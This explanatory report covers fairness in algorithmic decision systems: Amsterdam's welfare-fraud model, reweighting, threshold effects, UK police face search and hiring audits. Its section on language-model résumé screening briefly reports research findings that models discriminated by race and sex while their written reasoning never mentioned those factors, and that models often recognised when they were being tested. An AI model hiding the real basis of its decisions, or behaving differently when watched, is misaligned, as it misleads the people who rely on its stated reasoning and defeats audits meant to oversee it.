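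Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of recorded addresses. It scored each application, and those above 0.56 went for further investigation. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) warns that bias often comes from using sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check used neither, and its designers also left out nationality and postcodes.

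The model's training data consisted of about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether it had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation, so the model could learn caseworkers' biases. The cases were also unusual, because someone had already found them suspicious. More than half were labelled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

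### Four measures of the first model

Lighthouse Reports compared the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |

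The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the second measure, because flags on them were more often wrong, and non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants were labeled investigation-worthy, so the measures could not all be equal across the two groups unless the model was perfect.

The city chose the third measure, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Officials were most concerned about the harm of needless investigations and wanted each group to bear an equal part of it. They rejected the second measure because they thought it was mainly about efficiency. The third is also easier to test, because the tester needs to know the true outcome only for people the model flagged.

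But the false positive share, which is the fraction of all applicants who are wrongly flagged, can understate the risk to an honest applicant. If a larger share of a group's cases are worth investigating, a smaller share of its members can be wrongly flagged. Among all applicants, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but among those whose cases were not worth investigating, they were 1.7 times as likely.

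On the city's measure, the first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the bias by nationality with reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, describe the standard formula:

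weight = Pr(group) × Pr(label) / Pr(group and label).

The numerator is how common a combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it is in the data. Suppose a training set has 600 Western applicants, 270 of them investigation-worthy, and 400 non-Western applicants, 240 of them investigation-worthy.

1. Across both groups, 510 of the 1,000 cases, or 51%, are investigation-worthy.
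2. If the label were unrelated to nationality, 51% of each group would have it, which is 306 Western and 204 non-Western applicants.
3. Dividing these expected numbers by the actual ones gives the weights.

| Training cases | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 270 | 306 | 1.13 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 330 | 294 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 204 | 0.85 |
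| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 160 | 196 | 1.23 |

The model then trains on data in which both groups seem to have the same base rate, so features correlated with nationality are less useful for predicting risk. Amsterdam's weights moved in these directions, though the exact values may have come from a different formula.

The city had tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff had rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. In this pre-pilot, the reweighted model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the public Algorithm Register of government algorithms, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive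 characteristics.

However, full-time parents who were not worth investigating had already been more likely to be flagged than similar non-parents, and reweighting widened the gap. Because nationality was not an input to the model, reweighting could work only by changing how the model used its 15 features, which affected everyone who shared them. The city missed this because it did not include parenthood in its bias analysis.

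Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets with accurate labels to study who is worse off after reweighting. In one scenario, a minority made up 20% of the population and had a base rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for the majority. Reweighting roughly halved the gap in selection rates and cut the gap in false negative rates from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points. About three-quarters of the reduction in the false negative gap came from missing more cases in the minority, whose false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the increase in missed minority cases.

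Reweighting pulls each group toward the overall base rate, which is close to the majority's, so it affects a small group more. In medicine the extra missed cases are a harm, but Amsterdam wanted fewer flags for the group with the higher base rate.

### The 2023 pilot

The city then piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. (The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the register.) The bias reversed, so that Dutch applicants had a higher false positive share than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The model also sent more people for investigation than before, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers' had been.

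Project staff wanted about one more year to test and improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, told reporters that going back to caseworkers was also a decision in favor of a biased process.

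### What the threshold explains

Cases that merit investigation were probably much rarer among applicants than in the training data, which would explain the increase in investigations. Nobody knows what share of applicants merit investigation, but suppose it is 7%, the share that caseworkers flagged, and that half the training cases had the label. The odds that a typical applicant merits investigation are then 0.075 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 in the training data. If the score was accurate on the training cases and nothing else changed, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real chance of about 9%. To flag only people whose real chance was above 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports likewise concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have fixed the excess of flags.

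A change in base rates can also change a fairness result, even if the model stays the same. The next table shows the results if the first model's error rates for each group stayed the same but 7% of each group merited investigation.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45% | 27% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 91% | 89% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone | 41% | 24% |
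| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 44% | 26% |

The second measure has changed direction, so non-Dutch applicants now do worse on all four. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often right in the original figures only because more of that group had the label.

This can't explain why the bias in the pilot turned against Dutch applicants, because it would have the opposite effect. Assume the reweighted model had equal false positive shares when 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants were investigation-worthy. Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, non-Dutch applicants were then still about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch applicants. If both base rates fell to 7% and the error rates stayed the same, the false positive share would be 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants.

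Something else must have changed. The low threshold may have contributed, since changing the threshold can reverse a gap as well as change its size, but the city released totals for only one threshold. The features may have had a different relationship to errors among new applicants than among people already under suspicion. Staff may also have judged cases differently once their findings had consequences. If they were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants and men, fewer flags on those groups would count as wrong, and the model would seem biased against Dutch applicants and women, as the caseworkers had seemed. Totals by group can't distinguish between these explanations.

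Some of the reversal could also be chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, or 22% more women than men. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in six. If the model had instead wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, also a 22% difference, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in thirty. The city also failed to reproduce some of its earlier results when it reran the analysis, which is another reason not to read much into small differences.

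### Does improving one measure always worsen another?

Reweighting narrowed the gap in false positives between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports says this is mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ, and that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition".

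The impossibility theorems only rule out closing every gap completely, so a system that starts with large gaps may have room to narrow several together. The table shows the gaps between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants under the first model and after two hypothetical changes. In one, the city cancels a random fifth of the flags on non-Dutch applicants. In the other, better data let the model correct a fifth of its false positives and a fifth of its false negatives in each group.

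| Gap, in percentage points | First model | Flags canceled at random | Fewer errors in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 7.9 | 17.3 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 6.3 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 18.0 | 9.2 | 14.4 |
| Worth investigating, as a share of those not flagged | 11.9 | 14.6 | 9.5 |

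Canceling flags at random narrows three of the four gaps that Lighthouse Reports examined and leaves the other unchanged. But it widens the fifth gap, in the last row, and causes the model to miss more real cases. Better prediction narrows all five gaps, even though the base rates are as unequal as before.

The pattern that Lighthouse Reports found is still common when a developer adjusts a model without making it more accurate. In the simulation by Ionescu and colleagues, reweighting narrowed the gaps in both selection rates and false negative rates. But their figures imply that the gap in predictive values widened. These values were about 74% for the minority and 69% for the majority before reweighting, and about 77% and 68% afterward.

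### Moving a model to another state or year

The Amsterdam pilot was one small test, so it can't show how often fairness results fail to carry over. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Retiring Adult*, using US census surveys covering millions of people. For each state, they trained a model to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted its thresholds so that it selected Black and white people at equal rates. When they applied a model to other states, the rates were often unequal again, and the results were hard to predict. The adjustment lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in some states and by nearly five in others.

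Time mattered much less. A model that Ding and colleagues trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but the gap in selection rates stayed almost constant, with or without a fairness adjustment. The census data came from much the same nationwide survey each year. In Amsterdam, where the bias reversed within about two years, the population changed from people already under investigation to ordinary applicants.

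A developer who works in several places also has to decide whether to correct for each place separately or for all of them together. Adjusting thresholds separately in each state gave a national accuracy of 80.2%, compared with 79.2% for a single national adjustment. Both approaches nearly eliminated the national gap in selection rates.

Fairness methods may have been tested on too narrow a population. More than 300 research papers have used one dataset, UCI Adult, to predict whether people in a 1994 US survey earned over $50,000. So few Black people and women earned that much that a model could be right about most of them by predicting a low income. A standard model was 91% accurate for Black people and 93% for women, compared with 85% overall. When Ding and colleagues moved the income cutoff, the size of the fairness gaps and the accuracy lost by correcting them changed considerably.

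A model can also fail on one part of the population it was built for. Austria's public employment service developed AMAS to predict which job seekers would find work, so it could direct support to people with middling chances. Critics objected that the model lowered women's predicted chances. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, tested it on young job seekers in Vienna and found that it misclassified more than 30% of them. When it misclassified young women, however, it tended to place them among people with good prospects, who had low priority for support. Most of the corrections the researchers tried reduced the bias with only a modest loss of performance.

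### Hiring tests for language models

Employers have started to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to screen résumés. Testers usually adapt the audit study, giving a model two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name. The test also includes the instructions given to the model with the résumé, which may be quite different from an employer's.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that leading models of the time showed almost no bias when given short instructions not to discriminate. The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture. When these details came from Meta's careers page, three commercial models invited Black applicants to interview at rates 6 to 9 percentage points higher than white applicants with the same résumé. In one open model, Mistral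 Small, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Women also had an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one.

Asking the commercial models to reason step by step removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the instructions said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. In 63 cases where changing the applicant's apparent race or sex changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

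Correcting a model's internal activity carried over better. Karvonen and Marks used simple made-up prompts to find patterns in this activity that differed by race or sex, then set those patterns to a neutral midpoint while the model read real résumés. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting they tried. The method requires access to a model's internals, so they could test it only on open models, and they did not test it in a real company's hiring.

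The direction of bias can also depend on what a tester asks for. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 1% to 3%. Part of the gap came from the résumés' descriptions, which used words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers made those descriptions identical and told the models to act as an ordinary recruiter, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models they retested. When they told the models to act as a senior hiring expert, the male name, title and pronouns raised it in only one.

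Limiting the answers a model can give may make it appear biased. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), models that had to choose between two résumés mostly picked whichever came first. Minority candidates seemed to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of the comparison group, far below the four-fifths rule's cutoff of 0.8. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of the pairs equal, and the disparity disappeared. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found consistent differences between racial groups when models judged full résumés. When the models were given only a one-sentence evaluation of each candidate, they did not consistently favor any group, but their scores for the same candidate still changed unpredictably with the name.

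Some differences have causes other than the format. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) compared anonymous résumés that differed only in the languages listed, for jobs that did not ask for a particular language. Each pair appeared in both orders, which should balance out a preference for the first candidate. Every model tested still treated the language groups differently.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for multiple comparisons. But the models almost always identified a test when it was easy to spot. An employer's ordinary requests would not look like a test, so a model might respond to them differently.

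## How does the threshold change who is harmed?

An operator who can't change a model can usually still change its threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false flags and more missed cases, and a lower one does the reverse. When groups' scores are distributed differently, these changes affect the groups unequally.

### The costs behind a threshold

When scores are accurate probabilities, Corbett-Davies and Goel's rule puts the threshold at F/(F + M), where F is the cost of a false flag and M is the cost of a miss. Turned around, the rule gives the costs that a chosen threshold r implies:

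F/M = r/(1 − r).

An operator who sets the threshold at 0.5 treats a miss and a false flag as equally bad, while one who sets it at 0.1 treats a miss as nine times as bad. Operators don't always intend the weighting their threshold implies. If Amsterdam's cutoff of 0.56 corresponded to a 9% chance that an application merited investigation, the city was treating a missed case as about ten times as bad as a needless investigation, even though its officials worried most about needless investigations.

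Some scores aren't probabilities. Face recognition software, for example, produces a number for how similar two faces are. The operator then has to measure the error rates at several thresholds and choose the one with the lowest average cost per case:

p × FNR × M + (1 − p) × FPR × F,

where p is the base rate. This average doesn't depend on who bears the errors. Two thresholds can have the same average cost even if one of them puts nearly all the false flags on one group.

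### The gap can shrink while the ratio grows

Suppose the scores of people without the outcome follow a bell curve in each group. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, but the average is 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B. The share of each curve above the threshold is that group's false positive rate.

| Threshold | Group A | Group B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69% | 19 points | 1.4 |
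| 1 | 16% | 31% | 15 points | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 0.49 points | 4.6 |

After the threshold rises from 1 to 3, an operator who says the gap between the groups' rates of wrongful flags has almost disappeared and a critic who says group B has gone from twice as likely as group A to be wrongly flagged to nearly five times as likely can both be right. If each group has 10,000 people who should not be flagged, the change spares about 3,020 of them in group B and 1,570 in group A. Group B benefits more, but its share of the people wrongly flagged rises from 66% to 82%.

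The ratio grows with the threshold because a bell curve thins out faster the further it gets from its average. People in group B outnumber people in group A by about 1.5 to 1 near a score of 1, and by 4 to 1 near a score of 3. If both curves instead thinned out at the same constant rate, the ratio would be the same at every high threshold. COMPAS followed the bell-curve pattern, since the higher cutoff increased the ratio of Black to white defendants' false positive rates while roughly halving the difference between them.

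The gap between the two rates is the better guide to how many extra people are harmed, while their ratio shows how unequally the harm is shared. Either can mislead if it is reported without the rates themselves.

### Testing the UK's police face search

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for a face from a source such as a security camera or phone. The software returns a list of similar faces, and a threshold can exclude weak matches. For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the search algorithm, which is made by the company Cognitec.

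The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and police cadets, and a test database of about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly by sex among Asian, Black and white people. The database also held another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, where any face returned was therefore a false match. The table gives the share of those 3,914 searches that returned at least one face above the threshold. Its last column gives how often the software found the right person when the database included them.

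| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Right person found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.9% |

As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gap between the rates of false matches for Black and white subjects falls from 39 points to 5.5, while the ratio between them rises from about 4 to about 140. The ratio of 140 is very imprecise because the white rate of 0.04% has an equally large standard error, as one would expect if all the false matches among white subjects came from a single volunteer.

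At a threshold of 0.90, there were no false matches, but the software found the right person for 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and 87% of Black subjects. At 0.70, it found the right person for at least 99.7% of each group, but false match rates differed greatly between groups. The algorithm therefore comes close to equal false match rates at 0.90 and equal miss rates at 0.70, but the equal error rates criterion requires both at the same threshold.

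In 1,000 searches, half of them for people in the database, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds 8 more of those people and adds about 12 searches with a false match. Lowering it again to 0.75 finds two or three more people but adds 52 searches with a false match. By the cost formula, this second step makes sense only if missing the right person is at least 20 times as bad as returning a wrong one. It also raises the false match rate by 18 percentage points for Black subjects but only 2 for white subjects.

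A false match harms someone in the database, usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the search photograph, who may become a suspect. The risk to each group therefore depends on whom the police search for as well as on the algorithm. The laboratory estimated who would come top of the list if search photographs followed the make-up of arrests, about 1% of which were of Black women. With no threshold, every search for someone outside the database returns a wrong face. In 1,000 such searches, the top face would be a Black woman's about 40 times and a white man's about 470 times. A threshold of 0.70 cuts these figures to about 12 and 38, but raises Black women's share of the top false matches from 4% to 9%.

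Police choices can matter more than the algorithm. If the search photographs had been split evenly among the six groups, Black women's share at the same threshold would have been 37%. In South Wales, 24% of the people officers selected for on-the-spot face checks in 2025 were from ethnic minorities, who make up about 7% of the population, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

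The test differed from real searches in ways that could change these rates. Most of the volunteers' photographs were clear, while police often have a blurred image. The real database is also about 100 times as large, which gives a search more chances to find a lookalike. It also contains more people from some groups than others.

### Why police chiefs lowered the threshold again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 from an earlier review by the laboratory. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision the following month, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council acknowledged in its documents that the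 change greatly reduced the bias, but also recorded complaints that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, because a possible match may be the wrong person. Suppose real searches had behaved like the laboratory's at 0.90, with no false matches and 92% of the right people found. Then about 15% of searches would have been for someone in the database, and nearly three-quarters of the searches that used to return a match would have returned only wrong people. The actual loss of useful leads was probably larger than this implies, since poor photographs also lower the scores of correct matches. To measure it, the police would need to count how many of the discarded matches investigators had confirmed.

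The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports a chance of over 99% of finding the right person at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reached that rate, which suggests that the police use a threshold in that range. At those thresholds, at least 5.5% of searches for Black subjects outside the database returned a false match.

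The Home Office replied that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator checks the faces it returns, an investigating officer reviews any match, and police must find other evidence before acting. According to Bot Mutiny, police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know about that last requirement. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, complained that nobody had told it about the bias until the week before.

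The Home Office also said it had bought a replacement algorithm that police can use at settings with no significant differences between groups. That result also depends on the threshold. The current algorithm already has such settings for false matches, at 0.85 and above, but the police chose not to keep to a setting that reduced the bias. Forces still can't use the replacement. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on November 4, says it will be available to roll out "from next year". The inspectors found that month that the current algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

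Police made 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to software vendor CaraComp's summary of the inspection, *Facial recognition technology* (2026). The inspectors may not have counted matches in the same way as the police chiefs, so the rise from 56% doesn't prove that the threshold has dropped further.

### Comparing other police systems

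UK forces also buy face recognition from NEC and Idemia, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. The laboratory had already tested NEC's product on the same volunteers in 2022, but each company uses its own scoring scale, so a threshold of 0.80 doesn't mean the same thing in different products. A useful comparison would set both products to find the right person equally often and then compare false matches by group.

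Many published figures can't support that comparison. CaraComp cites research in which the most accurate system of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women older than 65 at 358 times the rate of Eastern European men between 35 and 50. That ratio could come from rates of 358 in a million and 1 in a million, which few people would notice, or from rates of about 36% and 0.1%.

Total error counts don't show which groups were harmed. In a trial of live face recognition, which scans passers-by, police in Western Australia reported nine incorrect alerts from 1.38 million faces, without showing which groups the nine people belonged to. That is about one incorrect alert for every 153,000 faces, or one for every 14 of the 122 arrests. A campaign group, Civil Liberties Australia, disputes how the police calculated the error rate. According to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of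 responsible police use* (2026), Essex Police paused its live system after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias.

### A separate threshold for each group

Another option is to give each group its own threshold. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro showed in 2016 how to choose thresholds, with randomization where necessary, so that error rates match across groups. This kind of post-processing changes a model's outputs after training, so an operator can apply it to a product bought from someone else.

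How well setting a separate threshold for each group works depends on why the error rates differ. In the bell-curve example, suppose half of each group has the outcome, and those people score 2 on average in group A and 2.5 in group B. Everyone in group B then scores half a point too high. With thresholds of 1 for group A and 1.5 for group B, both groups have false positive and false negative rates of 16%. A score of 1 in group A and a score of 1.5 in group B also both mean a 50% chance of having the outcome, so an operator who converted the scores to probabilities and flagged everyone above 50% would make the same decisions.

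Now suppose that people with the outcome score 2 on average in both groups, and everything else stays the same. Group B's scores now separate people with the outcome from people without it less well than group A's do, rather than being too high across the board. Changing a threshold can't fix this weaker separation.

| Policy | False positive rate (A / B) | False negative rate (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
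| Threshold of 1 for both groups | 16% / 31% | 16% / 16% |
| Threshold of 1 for A and 1.5 for B | 16% / 16% | 16% / 31% |
| The same thresholds, with a lottery in A | 16% / 16% | 31% / 31% |

The separate thresholds in the middle row only replace a gap in false positives with a gap in false negatives. This benefits honest people in group B if a flag leads to an investigation, but if it leads to a job interview, fewer of the group's capable applicants get one. To equalize both error rates, the operator can pick a random 22% of group A, ignore their scores, and flag a random 16% of them. The system then misses nearly twice as many real cases in group A as before, without helping group B.

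The complaint of unequal treatment is also most serious in the middle row. The threshold for group B now corresponds to a risk of 59%, compared with 50% for group A, so the operator flags someone in group A with a 55% risk but not someone in group B with the same risk. By the cost formula, a false flag counts as about 1.5 times as bad as a miss in group B but only equally bad in group A. The operator would need to justify that difference, for example by showing that a false flag does more damage to people in group B. For hiring tests in the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cutoff scores based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies even when group B's scores overstate their risk and a common cutoff therefore treats people with equal risk differently.

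Face searches look more like the second case. In the laboratory's test, false matches scored higher for Black subjects than for white subjects, but correct matches did not. On those clear photographs, thresholds of 0.75 for white subjects and 0.85 for Black subjects would have produced false match rates of 2.4% and 0.6% respectively, and the software would still have found the right person 99% and 97% of the time. In a real search, however, nobody knows who is in the photograph, so an officer would have to guess the person's ethnicity to choose the threshold.

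### When adjusted thresholds help

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, studied when this kind of adjustment works by applying a widely used tool, ThresholdOptimizer, to models for eight tasks, including lending, bail, health care and education. The tool automatically sets a threshold for each group. In the main test, Narla set it to equalize selection rates and measured the gap between the most and least often flagged groups before and after the adjustment.

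| Gap before the adjustment | Models | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 to 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Most of the failures in the top row came from how Narla measured the gap. Four involved groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, such as one Native American defendant in COMPAS. With those groups included, the tool seemed to widen one COMPAS model's gap from 55 to 71 points, but without them the gap narrowed from 39 to 19 points. The fifth failure was a model of student grades that had almost memorized its training records, so thresholds chosen on those records didn't suit new students. Its gap grew from 24 to 36 points, but fell to under 1 point when Narla chose the thresholds on records the model hadn't seen. Five of the 14 models also use the same law school data, so together they provide a little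 less evidence than 14 models with separate data would.

Large gaps usually narrowed, but sometimes with a large loss of accuracy. On the law school data, three models cut the gap by at least 96%. Two of them lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy, while the third lost 1 point.

The evidence that the tool harms models with small gaps is weaker. All four models in the bottom row predict loan defaults, using only two datasets. In one, from the lender Lending Club, a model flagged fewer than 4% of borrowers in every income group before the adjustment, so the gap could not have been large. Yet it flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest, although they defaulted only 1.4 times as often. After the adjustment, the ratio was almost exactly 1 because the model flagged about 40% of borrowers at every income level, although only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted.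 If a flag meant refusal, the poorest borrowers would have been refused at least ten times as often as before.

The fairness rule may not have caused all of that increase. The original models flagged people above a 50% risk, while the tool searched for thresholds with the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of defaulters it flags and the share of other borrowers it approves. Without a fairness rule, that goal means flagging everyone whose risk is above the base rate, 20% here. This counts a missed default as four times as bad as wrongly refusing a borrower, while the original threshold counted them as equally bad. Narla didn't test the new goal without a fairness rule, so the effects of the goal and the rule can't be separated.

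In the other dataset, on farm loans, whether the adjustment helped depends on the measure. One model's largest gap in flag rates between types of business grew from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, which Narla counts as harm. But partnerships went from being flagged 0.65 times as often as corporations to 1.04 times as often, much closer to equal. The share of businesses flagged had risen from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, so a small relative difference now produced a larger gap in percentage points.

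Narla advises operators to measure the gap before adjusting anything, and to measure it again afterward on large enough groups. The Lending Club model's original gap was only 2.4 points, so by that test it would have needed no correction.

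## How do group size and the level of grouping change an audit?

Narla's advice to measure gaps on large enough groups raises the question of how large is enough. In US hiring audits, the answer depends on how luck affects the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group.

If an employer interviews 60 of 120 men and 36 of 90 women, the interview rates are 50% and 40%. The women's rate is 0.8 times the men's, exactly the four-fifths rule's cutoff. A ratio below the cutoff doesn't by itself make a practice illegal.

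### How luck moves the ratio

Suppose an employer gives every applicant a 50% chance of an interview, and an auditor compares a group of 30 applicants with a group of 300. The small group's interview rate will be less than 0.8 times the large group's in about one audit in seven, and the large group's rate will be less than 0.8 times the small group's in about one in ten. The auditor therefore sees a sign of adverse impact in roughly a quarter of such audits, although the employer treats everyone alike.

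This table gives the chance that the smaller group falls below 0.8 by luck alone.

| Size of the two groups | Everyone has a 50% chance | Everyone has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 300 | 14% | 39% |
| 100 and 1,000 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 and 3,000 | 0.04% | 13% |
| 1,000 and 10,000 | Almost never | 2% |

False alarms are more common when few people are selected. If each of the 30 applicants in the group has a 10% chance of an interview, the employer would be expected to interview about 3 of them, and interviewing 2 instead cuts the group's selection rate by a third.

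A significance test helps to rule out luck. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the sizes of the groups, and p the selection rate for both groups together. Then

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

If both groups have the same chance, z is above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time, so auditors usually call a gap that large significant. Suppose the employer interviews 11 of the 30 and 150 of the 300. The ratio is 0.73, but z is only −1.4, so luck could easily explain the gap.

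The significance test can also miss real disparities. Suppose the employer gives members of the small group a 35% chance of selection and members of the large group a 50% chance, a true ratio of 0.7. With 30 applicants in the small group and 300 in the large one, the auditor finds a significant difference only about 36% of the time. With 300 and 3,000 applicants, the auditor finds both a significant difference and a violation of the four-fifths rule about 96% of the time. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment when the group is small.

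### Four million applications, pooled and by position

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses four years of records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5, and employers are unlikely to consider the others.

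The company tries to remove bias from each model, and its own researchers had found no concerning ratios in pooled results. Bommasani and colleagues confirmed the pooled finding, then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was significant.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correcting for many tests |
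|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Chance can't explain the pooled gap between Black and white applicants. With about 150,000 applications from one group and 640,000 from the other, the gap has a z-score of around 40. It still passes the four-fifths rule because the ratio is 0.90, above the 0.80 cutoff, and the rule doesn't take statistical significance into account.

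The last column is needed because hundreds of tests produce some significant results by luck. If 772 models each treated two groups identically, about 19 would still show a significant gap against a given group. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction sets a stricter standard for significance so that, on average, no more than 5% of the significant results are due to luck. It reduced the count for Black applicants from 136 positions to 82. Some of the 54 that dropped out probably have real disparities, since a stricter standard misses more of them. However, each test compares a group with whichever group did best in that position, so large gaps arise by luck more often than the standard test assumes.

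### How pooling hides a disparity

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, uses warehouse and finance jobs to explain the difference. Here is a version with numbers.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.71, for white applicants |
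| Finance job | 150 of 500 (30%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.60, for Black applicants |
| Both jobs pooled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the disparities cancel out. Bana said in an interview with Smith (2026), published as *Q&A*, that this was roughly the pattern in the data. The published results suggest a less symmetrical pattern. Only 4 positions showed adverse impact against white applicants after the correction, so few jobs can have resembled the warehouse job.

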